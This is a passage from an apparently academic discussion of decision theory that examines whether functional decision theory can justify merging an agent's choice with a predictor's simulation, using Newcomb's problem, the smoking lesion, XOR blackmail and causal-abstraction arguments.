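With an imperfect predictor, the agent also needs a rule for dividing its credence between being the real agent and being the simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin and is right 75 per cent of the time. On tails it simulates the agent, so there are two instances of the agent. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, so there is only one. "Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at a half and splits it between the two instances, so the agent has a 1 in 4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" gives each expected instance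 equal weight, which makes the chance 1 in 3. If the predictor instead always simulated the agent and reversed the answer a quarter of the time, it would be equally accurate, but both rules would give a chance of 1 in 2.

The table shows the advantage of one-boxing for the usual prize and for a prize of only $2,500:

| How the predictor works | Rule | Chance of being the simulation | Advantage, $1,000,000 prize | Advantage, $2,500 prize |
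|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin toss | thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $167 |
| coin toss | halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$125 |
| always simulates, then reverses 1 in 4 | either | 1/2 | $249,500 | $125 |

An agent that could commit in advance would one-box for either prize, because one-boxing is worth $499,000 more on average with the large prize and $250 more with the small one. Thirding always gives the same answer, since multiplying its figure by the expected number of instances gives the average advantage calculated in advance. Halfing gives a different answer for the small prize when the predictor tosses a coin, although this predictor is exactly as accurate as the one that always simulates.

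Cooper and colleagues extend the result about thirding to problems without literal simulations. They can assign credences under which the policy that is best in advance is also acceptable to a causal agent, provided that another process's probabilities of acting vary smoothly with the agent's own. A policy is acceptable if, when the agent expects to follow it everywhere else, no other action at the agent's present position would have better effects. Other policies can also meet this condition.

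In one of their examples, a twin dilemma, Dorothea acts once, while her twin Theodora acts twice and does not remember the first occasion. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Her probability of cooperating depends on Dorothea's as if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Thirding gives Dorothea a 6 in 7 chance of being one of the six simulations. Three policies are then acceptable to her: always defecting, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, and cooperating about 88 per cent of the time. The 88 per cent policy is the best of all possible policies, and the 36 per cent policy is the worst. A model with one variable for the shared policy would let her compare all the policies and choose the best.

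The approach is also limited because it requires accepting that the agent might be the simulation, which is easier to believe if the simulation has experiences. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, even if the predictor doesn't simulate anybody. They also let the agent give credence to being a process that observes something different, because otherwise a difference in the colour of the twins' shoes could stop a causal agent from cooperating. With these extensions, the credences look more like a record of what depends on the agent's policy than like beliefs about where the agent is.

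Their results also require that, once the policies are fixed, each instance randomizes independently. This fails if a predictor copies the agent's random numbers along with its code. The other process also must not respond to the agent's policy in sudden jumps, as a predictor would if it filled the box only for agents at least 90 per cent likely to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that, when jumps are allowed, there is a problem in which a causal agent can't accept the best policy under any reasonable assignment of credences. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, treats its action as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that can't occur.

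The agent's goals also matter. A simulated agent takes one box only if it wants the original to have the money. In the twin dilemma, Dorothea has to care about Dorothea's sentence even while she thinks she is probably a simulation run by Theodora. An agent that is unsure which twin it is, and wants money for whichever one it is, gains $1,000 by defecting in either case. With the merged variable, it would cooperate, because X ← 1 pays both twins more than X ← 2.

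## Whether the same exclusion would merge too much

Leaving out mismatches is enough to justify merging A and P only if it does not also merge pairs that functional decision theory keeps separate. In the smoking lesion problem, which tests this, smoking and cancer are correlated much as the choice and the simulation are in Newcomb's problem, yet an agent following functional decision theory smokes because the theory treats the two as separate.

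### Smoking and cancer as one variable

The renaming that turns Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, covers all five variables:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| S | code that takes one box (1) or both (2) | no lesion (1) or lesion (2) |
| A | takes one box (1) or both (2) | abstains (1) or smokes (2) |
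| P | simulation outputs 1 or 2 | no cancer (1) or cancer (2) |
| B | $1,000,000 if P = 1 | survival, worth $1,000,000, if P = 1 |
| W | B, plus $1,000 if A = 2 | B, plus $1,000 if A = 2 |

In a strict version of the smoking lesion problem, everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody else smokes or gets cancer. The equations are the same as those of Newcomb's problem. If the modeler allows only the empty intervention, (A,P) ← (1,1), and (A,P) ← (2,2), the agreement condition holds in the same six cases with the same numbers, so a two-valued X that merges smoking with cancer is a τ-abstraction. X ← 1 means abstaining and living, with a payoff of $1,000,000, and X ← 2 means smoking and dying, with a payoff of $1,000, so an agent that ranks its options by setting X gives up smoking.

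In the original problem, 1 per cent of people with the lesion do not get cancer and 1 per cent of those without it do. Smoking and cancer therefore sometimes differ without any intervention, so they cannot be merged exactly. But if the lesion still determines who smokes, the modeler can merge smoking with the lesion. Chance then enters after the merged variable, as it does with the clerk's misreading, and the model is again a τ-abstraction. Abstaining is worth $990,000 on average and smoking $11,000, the same as for one-boxing and two-boxing.

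Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They object, among other things, that nobody in a population of evidential decision theorists would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They prefer a problem called XOR blackmail, in which an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter asking for it. She then receives the letter, which the predictor sends only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't.

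The restricted merge goes wrong here too. Let 1 stand for paying and for a sound house, and 2 for refusing and for termites. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome doesn't change the ranking, and it gives the four combinations the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The agent has read the letter, so she can leave out the contexts in which it never comes. In the remaining contexts, her choice and the state of the house always match. If we merge them into one variable, paying looks better, because the only options left are losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. A functional agent refuses, since paying a blackmailer does nothing about termites.

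In XOR blackmail, functional decision theory does link the agent's choice to the predictor's forecast of it. But excluding mismatched interventions treats the forecast and the termites alike, so the definition of τ-abstraction and a list of matched interventions are not enough to justify a merge. Functional decision theory also needs the premise that the forecast depends on the same computation as the choice and the termites do not. Neither the state map nor the agreement condition supplies that premise.

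### Can a decision break the correlation?

A defender of the merge can reply that the lesion's correlation with the choice depends on how people decide. If people with the lesion thought the matter over and abstained, they would still get cancer. An exact simulation, by contrast, matches the agent whatever decision theory the agent follows.

This difference is real in ordinary cases, but the strict version removes it by stipulating that the lesion also determines how the deliberation ends. Yudkowsky and Soares's own formal treatment comes close to this, because the lesion determines whether the agent values smoking at $1,000 or at −$1, and so which of two decision functions it runs. The agent can't tell which one it has. If p is its probability of having the lesion, it calculates that smoking is better by p × $1,000, because setting the output of the smoking-lover's function changes nothing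 about the lesion. This calculation requires the agent to consider a smoking-lover who abstains and gets cancer anyway, which is the mismatched pair (1,2). Smoking-lovers who follow the theory never abstain, so the agent is considering a mismatch that never occurs, even though the theory excludes the mismatch in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that it can't occur.

Another reply appeals to randomized trials. It matters what the experimenter randomizes:

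| What the experimenter assigns | Does the simulation's output follow? | Does the cancer follow? |
|---|---|---|
| the act, at the last moment | no | no |
| the agent's way of deciding, early on | yes | no |
| S (the code or the lesion) | yes | yes |

Assigning the act breaks both correlations, so it doesn't distinguish the two problems. Assigning S doesn't distinguish them either. The problems differ only in the middle row, and the renaming hides that difference by using S for two different things. In Newcomb's problem S is the agent's way of deciding, while in the lesion problem it is a condition of the arteries that influences the way of deciding.

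Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work. Suppose that before the predictor makes its forecast, a causal decision theorist can bind herself to take one box, and that before any cancer spreads, she can bind herself not to smoke. She would gladly make the first commitment, because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health.

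The middle row doesn't depend on the conclusion that the merge is meant to support, because it describes only physical effects that both sides accept, not what anyone should choose. It also gives the right result for XOR blackmail, where a different way of deciding changes whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. But it concerns changes made before the prediction, and a causal decision theorist can still hold that deciding is like the top row. The trial can therefore show that termites and tumours don't belong in the cluster, but not that the simulation does.

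A defender can also say that no decision can make one function give two outputs. But in the strict lesion problem, no decision can produce abstinence with cancer either. Mathematics and working hardware guarantee the match between the choice and the simulation, and biology guarantees the match between the choice and the disease. To say that the agent *sets* the first match but *discovers* the second is to rely on the disputed premise of the argument from control, that a decision sets the function's output everywhere. The reply therefore gives the conclusion no independent support.

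### Cases with a shared computation

Restricting the merge to processes that share a computation excludes the lesion and the termites, but critics think it still merges too much. In an example from Schwarz, someone is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even miserably. Under the theory, he should therefore have children. The two choices come from one decision procedure, so the restriction allows the merge. Schwarz concludes that functional agents have a much worse life in this case than causal ones. A defender could compare the son to an agent who sees a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem and still leaves the $1,000 behind, but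 that comparison only helps with readers who accept that leaving the money is right.

In MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100 and the left box is free. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if she predicted "right". She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she predicted "right", and the agent can see the bomb. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if the agent's algorithm output "left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb.

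In the merged model, X ← left costs nothing and X ← right costs $100. But the agent has read the note, so it knows that taking the left box would combine a choice of "left" with a prediction of "right", which the merged model leaves out. This omission was harmless while the agent didn't know the prediction, because the combination was very improbable. Once the agent has seen the bomb, that combination is the only possible result of going left. A defender of the merge has to argue that the agent should still judge the policy by how it does across all the cases in which somebody might simulate it, and accept the loss in this one. The defender can't rely on the small error rate to show this, since the agent already knows what is in the box.

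### Matched interventions hide the causal structure

Leaving out mismatches also makes it harder to see how two events are connected. For example, Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which X2 copies X1 with one in which the two are independent. The first model allows the interventions X1 ← 0 and X1 ← 1, and the second allows only those that set both variables to 0 or both to 1.

Each model is a *uniform transformation* of the other. This means that, with suitable maps between the models' states and interventions, for any probabilities we assign to one model's contexts, we can assign probabilities to the other's so that the two models agree under every allowed intervention. The state map can leave every state unchanged, while the intervention map pairs X1 ← 0 in the first model with (X1,X2) ← (0,0) in the second. Both variables are 0 after either intervention, so the models agree even though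 X1 has an effect in only one of them.

Beckers and Halpern say that, as far as these interventions go, the two models do in a sense work the same way. They trace the problem to a conflict between the intervention map and the state map, not to the lists of interventions. If every state translates into itself, X1 ← 0 should translate into X1 ← 0, not into an intervention on both variables. They fix this by deriving the intervention map from the state map, as the definition of τ-abstraction does. X1 ← 0 then translates into an intervention that the second model doesn't allow, so neither model is a τ-abstraction of the other.

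This repair works only because the two lists differ. If the first model's list also allowed only (X1,X2) ← (0,0) and (X1,X2) ← (1,1), each intervention would translate into itself, the results would agree in every context, and the two models would be τ-abstractions of each other. Allowing the empty intervention distinguishes them again, because the independent model has contexts in which X1 and X2 differ when nobody intervenes.

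The restricted merge in Newcomb's problem does allow the empty intervention, but this shows only that A and P are linked, not how. Consider three low-level models:

- *Common cause:* A = S and P = S, as in the original model.
- *Choice causes prediction:* A = S and P = A, as when a "predictor" secretly waits for the choice before filling the box.
- *Prediction causes choice:* P = S and A = P, as when the predictor's machine sends its output to the agent's brain and controls the choice.

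For an agent with one-boxing code, the winnings are:

| Intervention | Common cause | Choice causes prediction | Prediction causes choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| (A,P) ← (1,1) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| (A,P) ← (2,2) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A ← 2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| P ← 2 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

The restricted merge allows only the top three rows, which are identical across the columns. So the merged model is the same in all three cases and always favours taking one box. Causal decision theorists agree only in the case where the choice causes the prediction. The merge leaves out the interventions that show why they disagree in the other two.

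Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss merging, but they have an example in which something outside the agent controls its choice and merging the two would lead to a plainly bad decision. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent habitually takes $1, so that it takes $100 only when a ray has struck. If we merge the choice with the ray and allow only matched settings, taking $100 comes with the hospital bill, for a net loss of $900, so merging favors $1. If the agent habitually takes $100 instead, the matched pairs are $100 without a ray and $1 with one, so merging favors $100. Merging therefore favors whichever habit the agent already has. A functional agent takes the $100, because the ray doesn't depend on what its algorithm outputs.

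### Tampering with one of the machines

The most direct objection to leaving out mismatches is that someone could produce one. A technician could change the output of the predictor's machine and leave the agent alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as common sense that if one thing really causes another, manipulating the first in the right way is a way of changing the second. On this approach to causation, being able to change one event without changing the other is evidence that they are separate events.

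Some variables can't be set independently of each other. Nobody can make a ball scarlet without making it red. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that a property can have effects even though it supervenes on other properties, meaning that it can't change unless they do. His account of causation has a condition for such cases, *independent fixability*. Variables satisfy it if an intervention could set each of them to any of its values, whatever values the others have. Redness and scarlet fail this condition, so a causal model need not include a ball that is scarlet but not red. If A and P failed it too, the modeler would have a good reason to leave out (2,1) and (1,2).

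But A and P pass the condition, because they are outputs of two machines in two places and each can be set without changing the other. The merged variable X fails it with respect to A and P, because nobody can change X without changing at least one of them. This is a reason to keep X out of the low-level model, but it doesn't justify excluding mismatches between A and P.

One answer is to represent tampering with separate variables. Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar for the predictor's errors, using a separate node that records whether the prediction is accurate. Let A and P now stand for the results of the two computations, H for what the agent's hand does, and Q for what the predictor's screen shows. H copies A and Q copies P unless somebody tampers. The winnings depend on H, and the content of the box depends on Q. The modeler can merge A and P into X and still allow H ← 2 and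 Q ← 2. With one-boxing code, these interventions give winnings of $1,001,000 and $0 respectively, as they should, and the merge remains a τ-abstraction even in contexts where somebody tampers with H or Q.

This answer has two drawbacks. First, the merged model now includes the intervention that causal decision theorists rely on, as H ← 2. The model no longer prejudges the dispute, but it also no longer favours taking one box without a further argument that a decision sets X and not H. Second, the technician could tamper earlier, by changing a number halfway through one of the computations. A and P would then differ again, and the modeler would have to move the merged variable further back. Only the output of the abstract function is safe from all such tampering, and supposing that output to be different is the impossible supposition that the merge was meant to avoid.

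The other answer is that a machine no longer runs the algorithm after someone has tampered with it. A calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 because of a loose wire is not adding. On this view, A ← 2 leaves only one instance of the algorithm rather than making two instances disagree. All genuine instances match, and the modeler can leave out machines that no longer run the algorithm.

The drawback is that the choice and the simulation then match by definition. The simulation would belong to the cluster only if nobody had interfered with it, whereas a cluster in causal abstraction has the same members in every context and under every intervention. The agent also can't conclude from the definition alone that the box is full. It has to know that neither machine has a loose wire, which is an empirical question. And someone who wants to merge smoking with the lesion can make the same exclusion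 by counting only acts that the lesion, or its absence, produced in the usual way. If a doctor prevents a person with the lesion from smoking, that person hasn't "abstained" in the relevant sense, so smoking and the lesion still match in every case that counts. A defender who rejects this definition but keeps the one for algorithms must again appeal to what is special about computation.

### From a lesion to a full simulation

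If computation is special, there should be some point at which a process starts to count as computing the agent's choice. MacAskill argues that no such point is plausible. He starts with a process that, like the lesion, tends to cause both one-boxing and money in the opaque box. Functional decision theory treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that another agent examines the process, sees that it will make somebody take one box, and puts the money in. He presumes that functional decision theorists would now recommend taking one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an agent should matter. There are also cases in between, in which the added agent understands little or nothing of what they are doing. In a second sequence, he makes the process itself gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor, so at some point a tiny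 physical change has to switch the recommendation.

The restricted merge has no such jump, so the jump comes entirely from the premise about shared computation. If the choice and the box's contents always match when nobody intervenes, the restricted merge recommends taking one box at every stage, whether a lesion or a simulation produces the match.

The trial that assigns a way of deciding removes the first of MacAskill's jumps, although not in the way he expects. Suppose the intermediary examines only the lesion. Changing how the agent decides while leaving the lesion alone would not change what the intermediary does, so a functional agent should take both boxes with or without the intermediary. If the agent's own way of deciding instead determines what is in the box, changing it changes the contents, again with or without an intermediary.

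Standard statements of Newcomb's problem often don't specify which kind of case they describe. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version by the philosopher Howard Sobel in which a psychologist has predicted 199 of 200 people correctly. The psychologist may know of a gene that predetermines the choice, or may have studied the person's childhood or responses to inkblots. A causal decision theorist takes the money either way, but a functional decision theorist would have to ask whether the psychologist would have noticed if the person's reasoning had been different and the gene the same.

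MacAskill considers the response that a functional agent should take both boxes when the predictor isn't modelling its reasoning. He objects that the theory then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. The objection is serious for anyone drawn to one-boxing by the predictor's track record alone, and evidential decision theory fits that intuition better.

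The pragmatic variant of functional decision theory, put forward in 2026, accepts that the recommendation switches and says that it should. On this view the switch comes where a testable equivalence between the agent's decision process and the predictor's first appears. Its own sequence starts with nationality:

| How the predictor forecasts | Does the forecast track how the agent decides? | Recommendation |
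|---|---|---|
| by nationality | no | both boxes |
| by a shrewd person's gut feeling | to a limited extent | usually both boxes |
| by simulating the agent | yes | one box |
| by simulating an agent that can tell when it is in a simulation | yes, but the two runs have different inputs | one box if simulated, both if real |

A Scot who knows that the predictor expects all Scots to take one box should take both and leave with $1,001,000. An English person might profit from faking a Scottish accent, but only if the accent fools the predictor, in which case the predictor is really using accent to make its prediction.

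The variant's recommendation to take both boxes with the shrewd person fits badly with its own threshold for taking one box, which with the usual payoffs is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real equivalence. A good judge of character may well notice more than one in a thousand changes of mind. The variant would recommend both boxes only if the judge were much less perceptive or the prize were smaller. It should therefore switch towards one box well before the simulator. In the bottom row, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, only the two agents' policies could share a variable, not their choices.

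Causal decision theory also has sudden switches, so a sudden switch is not by itself an objection. Suppose a wire connects the opaque box to a detector for the lesion, and an engineer moves one end so that the agent's own choice controls the box. A causal agent that took both boxes before the change should take one afterwards, although the choice and the box may be as strongly correlated as before. Moving the wire changes what would happen under A ← 2, which a causal decision theorist regards as the relevant fact. In MacAskill's sequence, A ← 2 has no effect on the box at any step, including the last. What changes along the sequence is whether the box would have been different if the agent's way of deciding had been changed earlier, and a functional decision theorist has to treat that as the relevant fact instead.
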